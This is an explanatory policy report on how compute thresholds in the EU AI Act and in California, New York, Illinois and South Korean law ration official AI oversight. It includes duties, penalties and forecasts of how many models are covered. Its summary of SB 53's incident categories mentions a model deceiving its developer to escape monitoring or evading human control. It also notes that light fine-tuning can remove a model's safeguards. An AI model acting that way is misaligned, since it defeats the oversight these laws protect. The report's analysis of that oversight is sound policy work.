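# Compute and capability thresholds as a way to ration AI oversight

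## Why an overseer with limited staff sets a threshold

Some laws on advanced AI sort models by the number of arithmetic operations used to train them. A developer who exceeds a set number takes on extra duties, such as testing the model for dangers or reporting serious incidents. Developers who stay under it must still follow other laws. Researchers call this number a compute threshold. It is 10^25 operations under the EU AI Act and 10^26 under the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025). A capability threshold instead sorts models by the level of ability they reach in tests.

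The practical case for a threshold is that there are far more models than an overseer's staff can evaluate, so they need some way to choose among them. Hugging Face (2026), a company that hosts AI models for the public to download, counted more than 2 million public models on its site in 2025. The AI Security Institute, a British government body, had evaluated over 30 models in its first two years or so, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. The two counts aren't directly comparable, because Hugging Face's includes models far too small to worry a safety agency and omits those that companies keep on their own servers, while the institute set out to test only state-of-the-art systems. But if even one in ten thousand public models deserved an expert's attention, that would be 200 models, several times the number the institute evaluated.

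### Compute, benchmarks and open weights

To train a model, a computer processes a large amount of data and adjusts the millions or billions of numbers inside the model. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) defines training compute as the total number of operations this takes. Most of them are floating-point operations (FLOP), which are additions and multiplications of numbers with a decimal point. FLOP here refers to a total count, whereas a chip's speed is measured in operations per second.

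Heim and Koessler give the example of the Nvidia A100, a processor common in AI data centres in the early 2020s. It is rated at 312 trillion operations a second, so it performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at full speed. A developer would need roughly 53,000 of these chips for a week to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations, and ten times as many to reach California's threshold of 10^26. Heim and Koessler estimate that renting the processors would cost about $7 million for the first and $70 million for the second. These estimates are low because they assume an hourly price that the two researchers call rather optimistic and leave out salaries and all computing beyond the main training run.

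*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives standard definitions of the remaining terms. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, usually with a numerical score, used to compare AI systems. A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and an open-weight model is one whose weights anybody can download. Fine-tuning is further training, on additional data, that adapts a finished model to a particular task or makes it more useful in general. Heim and Koessler note that developers fine-tune the same model many times, and that these developers are often companies other than the one that built it. This probably helps explain why a public model library holds millions of entries, and it makes it harder to say what counts as one model.

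### Triage and its two errors

Hospitals have faced the same shortage for much longer, and they handle it with triage, sorting patients by urgency to decide whom to treat first. *Exploring the concept and structure of obstetric triage* repeats three conditions that the physician Iserson and his co-authors set for using the word in emergency medicine: care is at least moderately scarce, a professional assesses each patient, and an officer assigns priorities by a fixed system, usually an algorithm or a list of criteria. A compute threshold meets the first and third conditions but does badly on the second, because no official looks at a model before it is sorted. The developer adds up its own operations, and the total determines which side of the threshold the model falls on. A form that patients fill in at the door might be a closer medical comparison.

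Still, the parts are the same: a test quick enough to run on every case, a cut-off score at which a case moves up the queue, and a review that takes much more work. For an AI model, that review means experts evaluate what it can do and assess the harm it might cause. Regulators in other fields work this way too. Heim and Koessler cite the US Environmental Protection Agency, whose ecological risk assessments first check whether a contaminant has passed a certain concentration and go on to a thorough study only if it has.

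A quick test errs in both directions. In medicine, undertriage means that staff underestimate a patient's urgency, and overtriage means that scarce care goes to someone who did not need it (Nguyen, Meczner and colleagues, 2022, *Triage Errors in Primary and Pre–Primary Care*). The AI counterpart of undertriage is a missed model, which warrants close review but falls below the threshold. The counterpart of overtriage is a needless review, in which experts examine a covered model (one above the threshold) that turns out not to warrant it.

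Trauma surgeons treat undertriage as a worse error than overtriage. Nguyen and colleagues report that the American College of Surgeons has suggested an acceptable undertriage rate of 5% for trauma patients and an acceptable overtriage rate of 25% to 35%. They add that high overtriage occurs in emergency departments where a rapid scan soon lets staff downgrade the patient. An AI agency can tolerate similar overtriage to the extent that it has a similarly quick way to identify models that need less oversight.

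To illustrate the effect of moving the cut-off, suppose that developers release 1,000 models in a year and that 20 of them warrant close review. The agency has staff for 25 reviews. If more than 25 models are above the cut-off, it picks which ones to review at random.

| Cut-off | Covered models | Missed models | Covered models that do not warrant review | Models warranting review that staff reach |
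|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 10 | 12 | 2 | 8 |
| Middle | 25 | 6 | 11 | 14 |
| Low | 100 | 2 | 82 | 4 or 5 |

As the cut-off falls, missed models drop from 12 to 2 and the candidates for needless review climb from 2 to 82. This trade-off between the two errors would hold for an agency of any size, but the last column depends on staffing. With the high cut-off, 15 of the 25 reviews go unused while 12 models that needed one fall outside the covered group. With the low cut-off, the law misses only 2 models, but the staff review fewer of the worrying ones than under either stricter rule, because a random quarter of the covered group contains only four or five of them. Another 13 or 14 are covered but not reviewed. These may be little safer for the public than missed models, although their developers at least have legal duties to meet.

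Chan, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions*, work out how the best threshold depends on capacity for services such as hospital screening. In their example, an algorithm ranks 100 people by need and alerts those above a threshold. One person in ten asks for the service without an alert, and six in ten ask after receiving one, so alerting the top 40 produces 30 requests. If the service has room for 40, ten places go unused, so it should alert the top 60 instead. If it has room for only 10 and chooses among requesters at random, people with little need take places from people with more, so it should alert only the top 30. The best threshold changes even though the ranking is equally accurate in both cases. In their simulation, based on sepsis warnings at eight hospitals, commonly used thresholds lost up to 40% of the benefit of the best threshold.

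Their formulas do not carry over to AI law, because patients choose whether to respond to an alert, while a developer above a legal threshold has to comply. But in AI law too, no one can call a cut-off too high or too low without knowing how many reviews the agency's staff can do. The agency can also raise that number by hiring. With staff for 100 reviews, the low cut-off in the invented example becomes the best of the three, and the agency finds 18 of the 20.

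Much of the damage in the bottom row comes from drawing models at random. An agency with a better test to use within the covered group could review the worrying models first and reach all 18 with its existing staff. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) recommends roughly this arrangement, with compute as a first filter, because people can measure and forecast it early, and measured capabilities as the trigger for additional safety measures. In theory, the paper favors a risk threshold, which directly limits the likelihood and severity of harm, as aviation regulators do, but it describes current estimates of AI risk as too unreliable to base a decision on.

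### Which reasons the lawmakers gave

Heim and Koessler argue that compute thresholds focus attention on the models most likely to cause large-scale harm, spare startups, small businesses and academic researchers the cost of compliance, and reduce the time regulators spend on enforcement. A single threshold can serve all these aims tolerably well because training compute rises with both a model's abilities and its developer's budget.

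These aims can conflict. Suppose a ten-person company's model is unusually good at designing pathogens. An overseer who wants to concentrate scrutiny on danger has to cover it, even though sparing small firms would mean exempting it. A rich company that releases forty near-identical large models can afford the paperwork, so concern for small firms gives no reason to exempt any of them, but an agency short of reviewers would want to examine only one or two. An overseer concerned only with danger would use the best available measure of capability, one concerned only with small firms would look at revenue, and one concerned only with workload would set the cut-off by how many reviews its staff can do. It therefore helps to check which aims the lawmakers stated.

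The EU justifies its threshold by the danger a model may pose. Its reasoning appears in recital 111 of the EU AI Act, one of the explanatory passages that precede the binding articles. According to the recital, systemic risks result from particularly high capabilities, and training compute is "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities". A model that meets the threshold is therefore presumed to have systemic risk. (Bengio and colleagues use "systemic risks" for harms that arise from how AI changes behaviour and institutions, and note that the EU uses the term differently.) The recital also provides for the European Commission to designate individual models with equivalent capabilities or impact, and allows thresholds to take account of how many users a model may affect.

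Recital 111 does not mention small firms or officials' time. It mentions the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models, only as a body that should consult scientists, industry and civil society. The recital calls for adjusting the threshold to reflect changes in technology and industry, such as better algorithms and more efficient hardware, but does not list a backlog at the AI Office as a reason to adjust it.

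The California Legislature gave two of the reasons for a threshold in finding (k) of SB 53: the need to track the frontier of AI research and alert policymakers and the public to serious risks from the "very most advanced" systems, and the aim of avoiding burdens on smaller companies behind the frontier. In finding (n), it acknowledged that models from smaller companies or from behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that the state may need further legislation.

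The bill's history reflects the concern for small firms. Its heavier duties fall on developers that exceed a revenue minimum as well as the compute threshold. According to a committee analysis for the California Assembly, the revenue minimum, then $100 million a year, was meant "to avoid over-burdening smaller startups". By the time of a later Assembly analysis, it had risen to $500 million, and developers that met only the compute threshold had to provide no more than a high-level transparency report.

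No finding in SB 53 mentions saving regulators' time. The closest provision requires California's Department of Technology to recommend each year from 2027 whether to update the law's definitions. The department must consider whether developers can tell early and simply that the law covers them, and whether outsiders can verify it. Rules that meet these criteria make it easier to decide which developers are covered, but they don't limit how many can be.

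The idea that thresholds ration official attention comes mostly from analysts. Heim and Koessler include enforcement costs in their argument. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) warns that a fixed threshold will cover more models every year and could strain governments' capacity to monitor and enforce. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) focuses on a shortage of expertise more than of staff time, and argues that cost and compute may be the only tenable proxies until governments have agencies able to evaluate AI risks well.

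The same paper treats covering a company by mistake as a minor problem, because the company merely does more paperwork than regulators intended. That seems right if the company only has to register, but wrong if coverage leads to an expert review, because the review takes a place in the agency's queue that another model could have had.

A compute threshold rations oversight in effect, because a rule that covers few models leaves the agency with few to examine. But neither recital 111 nor the findings of SB 53 state rationing as a purpose, and the reasons they do give do not require anyone to keep the number of covered models in proportion to the staff. A legislature that wanted only to catch dangerous models would have no reason to raise its threshold when reviewers fell behind.

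Anyone judging a threshold as triage needs to ask whether the covered group is small enough for the available staff to examine properly, and how much serious risk lies outside it. If the quick test and the staff stay the same, changing the cut-off to improve one tends to worsen the other, as in the invented table. The first question is easier for an agency to answer, because it can compare covered models with completed reviews from its own files but has no files on the models it missed. Hospitals discover their undertriaged patients afterwards, through second reviews, malpractice claims and, as Nguyen and colleagues also list, autopsies.

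## The thresholds now in law and the duties they trigger

The European Union, South Korea and three American states have passed laws that attach duties to a compute threshold. New York and Illinois chose California's figure of 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's. South Korea's government proposed the same figure, though accounts differ on whether it reached the final rules. The laws differ more in the duties they impose than in their thresholds. A small company just above California's threshold has to publish a short notice about each model and report serious incidents, while any company above the EU's has to assess and reduce its model's risks throughout the model's life.

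### The EU's two levels

The EU AI Act puts basic duties on providers of general-purpose AI models and heavier ones on providers of those with systemic risk. A provider is any person or organization, wherever based, that develops a model or has one developed and puts it on the EU market under its own name. The Act describes a general-purpose model as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. That is hard to check, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add a compute threshold. They treat a model as probably general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or can generate images or video from a text prompt. Training a model with one billion parameters (weights) on a large amount of data typically takes about that much compute.

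The 10^23 figure is only an indication. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP that can only transcribe speech falls outside the category, while an unusually versatile model trained with less than 10^23 falls inside it. The Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines, though they do not bind providers and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

At this level the duties are mostly paperwork. A provider must keep technical documentation for the AI Office and national authorities, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. A provider from outside the EU also needs a representative inside it. Providers who release a model and its weights free of charge under an open-source licence don't need the documentation or the representative, but they must still adopt the copyright policy and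 publish the summary.

The Act's legal test for systemic risk is whether a model has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model above 10^25 FLOP has them. The Commission expects the required level of capability to rise as the most advanced models improve, so the law uses a fixed number as evidence that a model meets a changing standard.

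Providers have to estimate a model's total training compute before starting the large pre-training run, the long first stage that gives a model its general abilities. If the estimate is above 10^25, they must notify the Commission within two weeks, which can be well before there is a model to test. In the notification, they give the compute to two significant figures and explain how they estimated it. A provider whose estimate is below the threshold has to keep counting compute, because later training of the same model adds to the total. If a provider fails to notify, the Commission can classify the model anyway and impose a fine.

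A provider can argue in its notification that its model, exceptionally, presents no systemic risk. The provider bears the burden of proof, and its arguments must manifestly call the presumption into question. The Commission wants benchmark results, or forecasts of them if training has not finished, and strongly advises providers to add details such as the model's size and training methods. It also considers how far the compute exceeds the threshold. It does not accept safeguards as a reason to exempt a model, though a provider can count them towards its duties to reduce risk. Those duties apply while the Commission decides. If the Commission agrees with the provider, the duties end, but the provider has to notify again if the relevant facts change substantially.

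This procedure can let an understaffed overseer remove a needless review from its queue after reading one set of arguments. How much time it saves depends on how many providers use it and how good their evidence is.

#### Modified models

The Commission treats everything a provider does to a model after the large pre-training run begins as part of the same model's lifecycle. A company that releases ten fine-tuned versions of one model therefore has only one model under the Act, which limits the number of cases.

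The Commission treats a company that modifies another company's model as a provider itself if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. For a model trained with 6 × 10^25 FLOP, that threshold is 2 × 10^25 FLOP. If the original model had systemic risk, the law presumes that the modified one does too, and the new provider has to notify the Commission. The Commission chose a fraction over a fixed amount because training on the same quantity of extra data takes more compute when the model is larger.

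If a company cannot find out or estimate how much compute the original model took, the test is a third of the relevant legal threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk. If the original took 3 × 10^26 FLOP, a company that knows the figure can use up to 10^26 FLOP on changes before it becomes a provider, thirty times as much as a company that does not know it. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently meet the one-third test. Ordinary fine-tuning falls far below it, so a company that uses a little fine-tuning to remove a powerful model's safeguards would count as a provider only if the Commission judged the modification by the change in risk rather than by compute.

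#### The extra duties

Article 55 of the Act sets out the main additional duties for providers of models with systemic risk. They have to evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and the hardware it runs on against attack. The Commission expects the risk assessment to continue throughout the model's life, with more thorough checks at regular intervals and before major decisions. Open-source providers of these models lose their exemption from the documentation requirements.

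The duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025. The European Commission says in its FAQ on the Act that enforcement starts on 2 August 2026. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### California's two tiers

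President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report to the federal government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data such as DNA. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025.

California adopted the 10^26 figure that September in SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). The enacted text, reproduced in the AGORA policy archive's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. A foundation model is one trained on broad data, designed for general use and adaptable to many tasks. The total includes operations from the original training run and from any later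 fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by rewarding good results) or other material changes, so a model can cross the threshold after release.

The law applies to developers. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained or begun to train a frontier model, and both used and planned computing power count toward the threshold. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

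Every frontier developer has to publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report needs only seven items, none of which describes how dangerous the model is: the developer's website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages the model supports, the kinds of output it produces, its intended uses and any general restrictions on its use.

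Frontier developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. These include harm from a catastrophic risk, deaths or injuries from loss of control of a model or unauthorised access to its weights, and a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. Frontier developers may not make false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or retaliate against safety staff who report a serious danger or a breach of the law.

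Large frontier developers have several further duties:

- They must publish, follow and annually review a frontier AI framework, a document explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risk.
- Their transparency reports must summarise each model's risk assessments, the results and the role of any outside evaluators.
- They must send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from using their own models internally, normally every three months.
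- They must give safety staff an anonymous way to raise concerns inside the company.

The framework must describe how the developer sets and tests for capability levels that could pose a catastrophic risk. SB 53 therefore uses compute as the first filter and capability as the second, as Koessler and colleagues recommend. But the developer chooses the capability thresholds, and officials do not have to approve them.

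The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must have helped with weapons such as biological ones, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded human control.

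The civil penalty, up to $1 million per violation, applies only to large frontier developers, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it. For a company just above the revenue minimum, each penalty is at most 0.2% of annual revenue. A smaller frontier developer that never publishes its transparency report breaks the law but does not face this penalty. Its safety staff can still sue it for retaliating against them.

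SB 53 gives state officials few duties. The Office of Emergency Services must review the incident reports it receives and publish an anonymised summary each year. No state official has to evaluate a model, and developers do not have to tell the state when they cross the 10^26 threshold. The threshold mainly determines which companies must examine themselves and publish an account of it.

When the Department of Technology reviews these definitions each year, it must also consider similar thresholds in federal law and international standards, and advise how to keep the definitions focused on frontier models and developers. It can only make recommendations, so the Legislature would have to pass a new law to change the 10^26 or $500 million thresholds.

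### New York and Illinois

According to JD Supra's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety*, the law New York's governor first signed defined a large developer as one that had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on compute for such models. The law also covered a smaller model if its developer had used a larger model, or that model's output, to train it to similar ability at a compute cost above $5 million. This technique, called distillation, can produce a capable model with comparatively little compute. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in Congress, has a similar cost test, set at $100 million for training.

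New York replaced its spending test with California's $500 million revenue test before the law took effect. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the same amendment cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The final text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines a frontier model in the same words as SB 53 and has no separate rule for distilled models. Aligning the two laws simplifies compliance for companies, but it removes a provision for distilled models, which the shared definition can miss.

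The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers frontier models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in New York, and exempts academic research at the state's accredited universities. Its duties largely follow California's, but it gives frontier developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident and lacks whistleblower provisions. The Act also creates an office within the Department of Financial Services to administer it. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) points out that this office can make rules. For instance, it may require further reports if it finds that they would improve safety and transparency.

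Large frontier developers must also file a disclosure statement with the office before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York. They must renew it at least every two years, and late filers can face a penalty of $1,000 a day. The office will publish a list of the developers that have filed, so it will know which large companies it oversees, whereas California's officials may not know which ones they oversee. Those developers pay proportional shares of the cost of running the law. The office can therefore charge them for more staff if its workload grows, so the threshold need not rise.

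Illinois followed on 6 July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The Springfield Business Journal quoted him complaining that Congress and the president had so far been unwilling to pass similar legislation. The law has the same 10^26 and $500 million tests, the 72-hour deadline for incident reports, and the same maximum penalties as New York's. Large frontier developers must file a disclosure statement every year from 2027 and pay their share of the state's costs. The law protects whistleblowers much as California's does.

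The main addition in Illinois's law is an annual independent audit of large frontier developers. Neither California nor New York requires one, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). From 1 January 2028, or 90 days after first qualifying, whichever is later, each large frontier developer must hire an auditor with access to experts in frontier model safety. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor examines unredacted documents and internal controls, and reports whether the developer has substantially complied with its framework and transparency duties. The developer then publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

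The audits add expert scrutiny without requiring Illinois to hire the experts. But auditors check whether a company has followed the required procedures, and the law does not require them to test the model. A company with a weak framework could therefore pass the audit by following it.

McDermott Will & Schulte's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* (2026) gives the Illinois law's effective date as 1 January 2027. The audits and the duty to publish a framework start a year later.

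### South Korea's uncertain number

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026 (Eichen, *A window into South Korea's AI Basic Act*). It requires operators of AI systems above a compute threshold to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout each system's life, and to set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents (IAPP, *Analyzing South Korea's Framework Act on the Development of AI*).

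The number comes from the decree that accompanies the Act. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) reports that the Ministry of Science and ICT set it at a cumulative total of at least 10^26 FLOP in a formal notice of the planned decree. The Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* gives the figure as 10^26 operations per second, but that looks like a mistake, because reaching that speed would take about 320 billion of the A100 chips that Heim and Koessler use as their example.

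It is unclear whether the final decree contains the compute threshold. *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management* (Yoo, 2025) reports that the ministry said in December 2025 it would finalise the decree largely as drafted, while suspending fines for a time. The International Trade Administration, a US government agency that advises exporters, lists training compute above 10^26 FLOP among the criteria for extra duties, along with state-of-the-art technology and a potentially broad impact on fundamental rights. However, Digital Policy Alert's *President signed Enforcement Decree of the Framework Act* reports that the decree signed on 21 January 2026 left out the drafted provisions on safety, transparency and enforcement.

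The ministry's announcement and the American advice make it more likely than not that the 10^26 figure applies, but a company close to it would need to check the Korean text. It would also need to know whether a system must meet all the criteria, in which case compute alone would not decide whether the law covers it.

### The regimes side by side

| Regime and tier | Metric | Level | Unit covered | Main duties | Supervisor | In force |
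|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose model | Training compute and type of output | Above 10^23 FLOP (indicative) | Model | Documentation, copyright policy, summary of training data | AI Office | 2 August 2025 |
| EU, systemic risk | Training compute (provider can rebut) | Above 10^25 FLOP | Model | The duties above, plus notification, evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports, cybersecurity | AI Office | 2 August 2025 |
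| California, frontier developer | Training compute, including fine-tuning | Above 10^26 operations | Developer | Basic transparency report, incident reports within 15 days, whistleblower protection | Office of Emergency Services; Attorney General | 1 January 2026 |
| California, large frontier developer | Training compute and annual revenue | Above 10^26 operations and $500 million | Developer | The duties above, plus a published framework and summaries of risk assessments | Office of Emergency Services; Attorney General | 1 January 2026 |
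| New York, both tiers | As California | As California | Developer | As California, but incident reports within 72 hours and no whistleblower rules; large developers file disclosures and pay costs | Office in the Department of Financial Services; Attorney General | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, both tiers | As California | As California | Developer | As California, but incident reports within 72 hours; large developers file disclosures, pay costs and undergo annual audits | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; Attorney General | 1 January 2027; framework and audits 1 January 2028 |
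| South Korea | Training compute, possibly with other criteria | 10^26 FLOP (accounts conflict) | AI system | Risk management throughout the system's life, incident response | Ministry of Science and ICT | 22 January 2026 |

The EU can correct mistakes in both directions, since providers can rebut the presumption and the Commission can designate models below the threshold. California's law defines coverage by compute alone, so it covers the developer of a harmless model trained with 1.1 × 10^26 operations but not the developer of a dangerous one trained with 0.9 × 10^26. No official can make exceptions. This makes the law easy to apply, because nobody has to review arguments for exceptions, but both kinds of error remain until the Legislature changes the law.

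The laws also differ on companies that modify someone else's model. The EU applies its one-third test. SB 53 counts the original training run towards a model's total, but it defines a frontier developer by the computing power the developer itself has used or intends to use. On the most natural reading, a company that fine-tunes another company's frontier model is not a frontier developer unless it uses more than 10^26 operations of its own. A court might read the two definitions differently.

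### A worked case

Suppose an American firm with $200 million in annual revenue trains a general-purpose language model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP and sells access to it worldwide. That is 30% of the compute needed for the firm to count as a frontier developer under the laws of California, New York and Illinois, so it would have no duties under those laws, whatever its revenue. The model would also be below South Korea's threshold of 10^26 FLOP.

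In the EU, the model's training compute is 300 times the level that indicates a general-purpose model and three times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. The firm should estimate the total before the large pre-training run and notify the Commission within two weeks, reporting 3.0 × 10^25 FLOP and its method of calculation. When it puts the model on the EU market, it needs the documentation, the copyright policy, the summary of training data and a representative in the EU. It also has to evaluate the model, reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. The EU's code of practice sets out specific measures the firm can adopt to meet these duties.

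The firm could try to rebut the presumption. Benchmark scores well below those of the leading models would be the right kind of evidence, and the fact that its compute is not far above the threshold would probably help. The duties would still apply until the Commission accepted the argument. If the firm ignored them, it could be fined up to €15 million, because that fixed sum is higher than 3% of its turnover, which is $6 million.

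The firm could instead stay out of the EU market, and then none of the five regimes would cover the model. Avoiding European customers would not be enough, because if an American customer built the model into a product and sold that product in the EU, the Commission would treat the firm as the provider unless the firm had clearly and unequivocally excluded distribution and use there.

If the firm trained the model with another 8 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning, the total would reach 1.1 × 10^26 and the firm would become a frontier developer in California. It would then have to publish the seven-item report when it released the modified model, report critical incidents and protect whistleblowers, but it would not need a framework. If it then became an affiliate of a company with $400 million in revenue, their combined revenue of $600 million in the previous calendar year would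 put it in the upper tier. At the original 3 × 10^25 operations, even a firm with $50 billion in revenue would have no duties under the three state laws.

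## How many models are covered, and how many people review them

Outsiders can only estimate how many models are above 10^25 FLOP, because leading developers publish fewer training details than they once did. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, has a list through mid-2025 of 33 models that it believes took at least 10^25 FLOP to train. Another 22 probably took less, but Epoch AI could not rule them out. Only two of the 33 were above California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP: xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, for which the estimate of 1.5 × 10^26 is speculative.

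Epoch AI looked for candidate models among recent releases by companies with enough hardware, high scorers on benchmarks and leaderboards, and the most-downloaded large models on Hugging Face. It calculated a model's compute from its size and amount of training data, or from the chips and training time, where the developer had disclosed them. For many of the others, it estimated compute from benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fitted a curve relating compute to score using models whose compute it knew, then read off the compute that matched the other model's score.

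To check this method, Epoch AI hid the true figure for one known model at a time and estimated it. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For Qwen-2.5 72B, a Chinese model, the method gave 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the EU's threshold, when the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24, which is below it.

Eight of the 33 models have no numerical estimate. They include OpenAI's o1 and o3, which do extra computation while answering and so may not fit the same curves. Epoch AI included o1 and o3 because of their performance and the amount of hardware OpenAI had. It rates nine of the 33 entries as high-precision, 14 as low-precision and ten as speculative. Leaving out the speculative entries gives 23 models, while adding the 22 uncertain ones to the full list gives 55.

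The AI Office should have a better count, because providers must notify the Commission of these models. The European Commission says its AI Office has received information from providers of the most advanced models since 2025. The AI Act also requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets. A complete list would replace the outside estimates, at least for models on the EU market.

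### Why some reports gave 12 and others more than 30

Two blog posts from the consultancy Tech Jack Solutions gave very different totals for spring 2026, both credited to Epoch AI. *12 AI Models Now Exceed the EU AI Act's Systemic Risk Threshold* gave the April figure as 12 "notable" models. *The 44x Problem* put the total at more than 30 by 2 May, 12 days after the date it gave for the lower figure. It suggested that developers had released many models in between or that Epoch AI had revised its method.

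A sudden jump is unlikely, since Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* already counted over 30 in June 2025. The posts are also weak evidence. Tech Jack Solutions acknowledges that it has no working link for its Epoch AI figures. It also reports that frontier training compute grew about 44-fold a year from 2023 to 2026, whereas Epoch AI gives about fivefold a year since 2020.

Careful people can still reach different totals from the same database. One reason is that some developers don't disclose how much compute they used. Epoch AI's interactive chart shows only models with a compute estimate, so anyone counting its points will miss models like o1 that appear on the list.

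Counting only notable models can leave out many that are above a threshold. Epoch AI calls a model notable if it is state of the art, highly cited, expensive to train, widely used or historically significant. *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (Epoch AI, 2025) reports at least 324 known models that were probably above 10^23 FLOP. Of these, 156 were notable, and only 84 of those had a specific compute estimate. The gap between all models and notable ones should be smaller at 10^25 FLOP, because very large models tend to be notable, but it will widen as the leading models move further past that level.

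The count also depends on whether variants are treated as separate models. Epoch AI treats DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 as one model because the Chinese company DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further. This resembles the Commission's rule that later training is part of the same model's lifecycle. But Epoch AI lists o1 and GPT-4o separately, although it thinks OpenAI probably built o1 on a model at least as capable as GPT-4o. If that model was GPT-4o itself, the Commission might count one model where Epoch AI counts two.

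None of this explains where the figure of 12 models came from. The 33 models on Epoch AI's list come from 12 developers, so somebody may have mistaken the number of developers for the number of models, but that is a guess. The figure of about 30 has much better support, though it describes mid-2025 and is probably too low for late 2026.

### Forecasts for a fixed threshold

The largest training runs have grown about fivefold a year. If that trend continues, a run the size of today's largest will be one twenty-fifth the size of the largest in two years, and companies well behind the leaders will be able to afford it. A fixed threshold therefore covers more models each year.

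Kumar and Manning's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* estimates how fast this will happen. It starts with the total compute used for AI, which it assumes will grow 4.1-fold a year, and estimates how much of it developers will use for training. It then divides the training compute among models of different sizes, following the pattern of past years, and counts the models above each threshold.

Their median forecast is 77 models above 10^25 FLOP and 24 above 10^26 by the end of 2026, rising to 165 (range 103 to 306) and 81 (range 45 to 148) by the end of 2028. They expect each year to add more models than the last, whereas a threshold that rose with the largest training run would cover a much steadier number.

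In a May 2025 forecast, Epoch AI estimates the largest training run in each future year by multiplying spending on hardware, performance per dollar and the length of the run. It assumes that other models will be spread out below that record much as they have been since 2010, with a few close to it and many far smaller, and that the number of notable models will be 18% higher each year. It then draws that many models at random from the spread and counts those above the threshold.

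By this method, Epoch AI expected about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with 10 in a conservative scenario and 80 in an aggressive one. That is close to the 24 that Kumar and Manning expect at nearly the same date. The agreement is limited evidence that the forecasts are right, because both extrapolate past growth and past patterns in model size, and a break in either would make both inaccurate. The forecasts also diverge later, with Epoch AI's reaching 80 models by 2028, about a year before Kumar and Manning's, and 235 by 2030.

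The estimated number of covered models depends heavily on the spread of model sizes. Epoch AI found that using the spread from one unusual year instead of another could double or halve the estimate. In the first years, the estimate is also very sensitive to how many developers train models with more than a tenth of the record amount of compute.

#### What has happened since

Epoch AI's median forecast was that ten models would exceed 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2026. Its published estimates include only three: Grok-3, Grok 4 and, speculatively, Claude Opus 4. In a summary that links to polling data from July 2026, Epoch AI still lists Grok 4, released by xAI in July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. At fivefold annual growth, the largest run should have reached about 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP by summer 2026.

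Developers may have slowed down, or they may have trained such models without disclosing the compute. The second explanation seems likely to account for much of the shortfall, given how little developers now publish. However, some evidence suggests that growth is slower than Kumar and Manning assumed. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, while Kumar and Manning assumed 4.1-fold annual growth in computing use. Chip sales and computing use can grow at different rates, though, because companies can get more out of the chips they already own.

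Slower growth would delay the increase in covered models more than prevent it. In Epoch AI's conservative scenario, companies finish the computing clusters already under construction and then stop raising their investment, but 61 notable models still exceed 10^26 FLOP by 2030.

### The people available to review them

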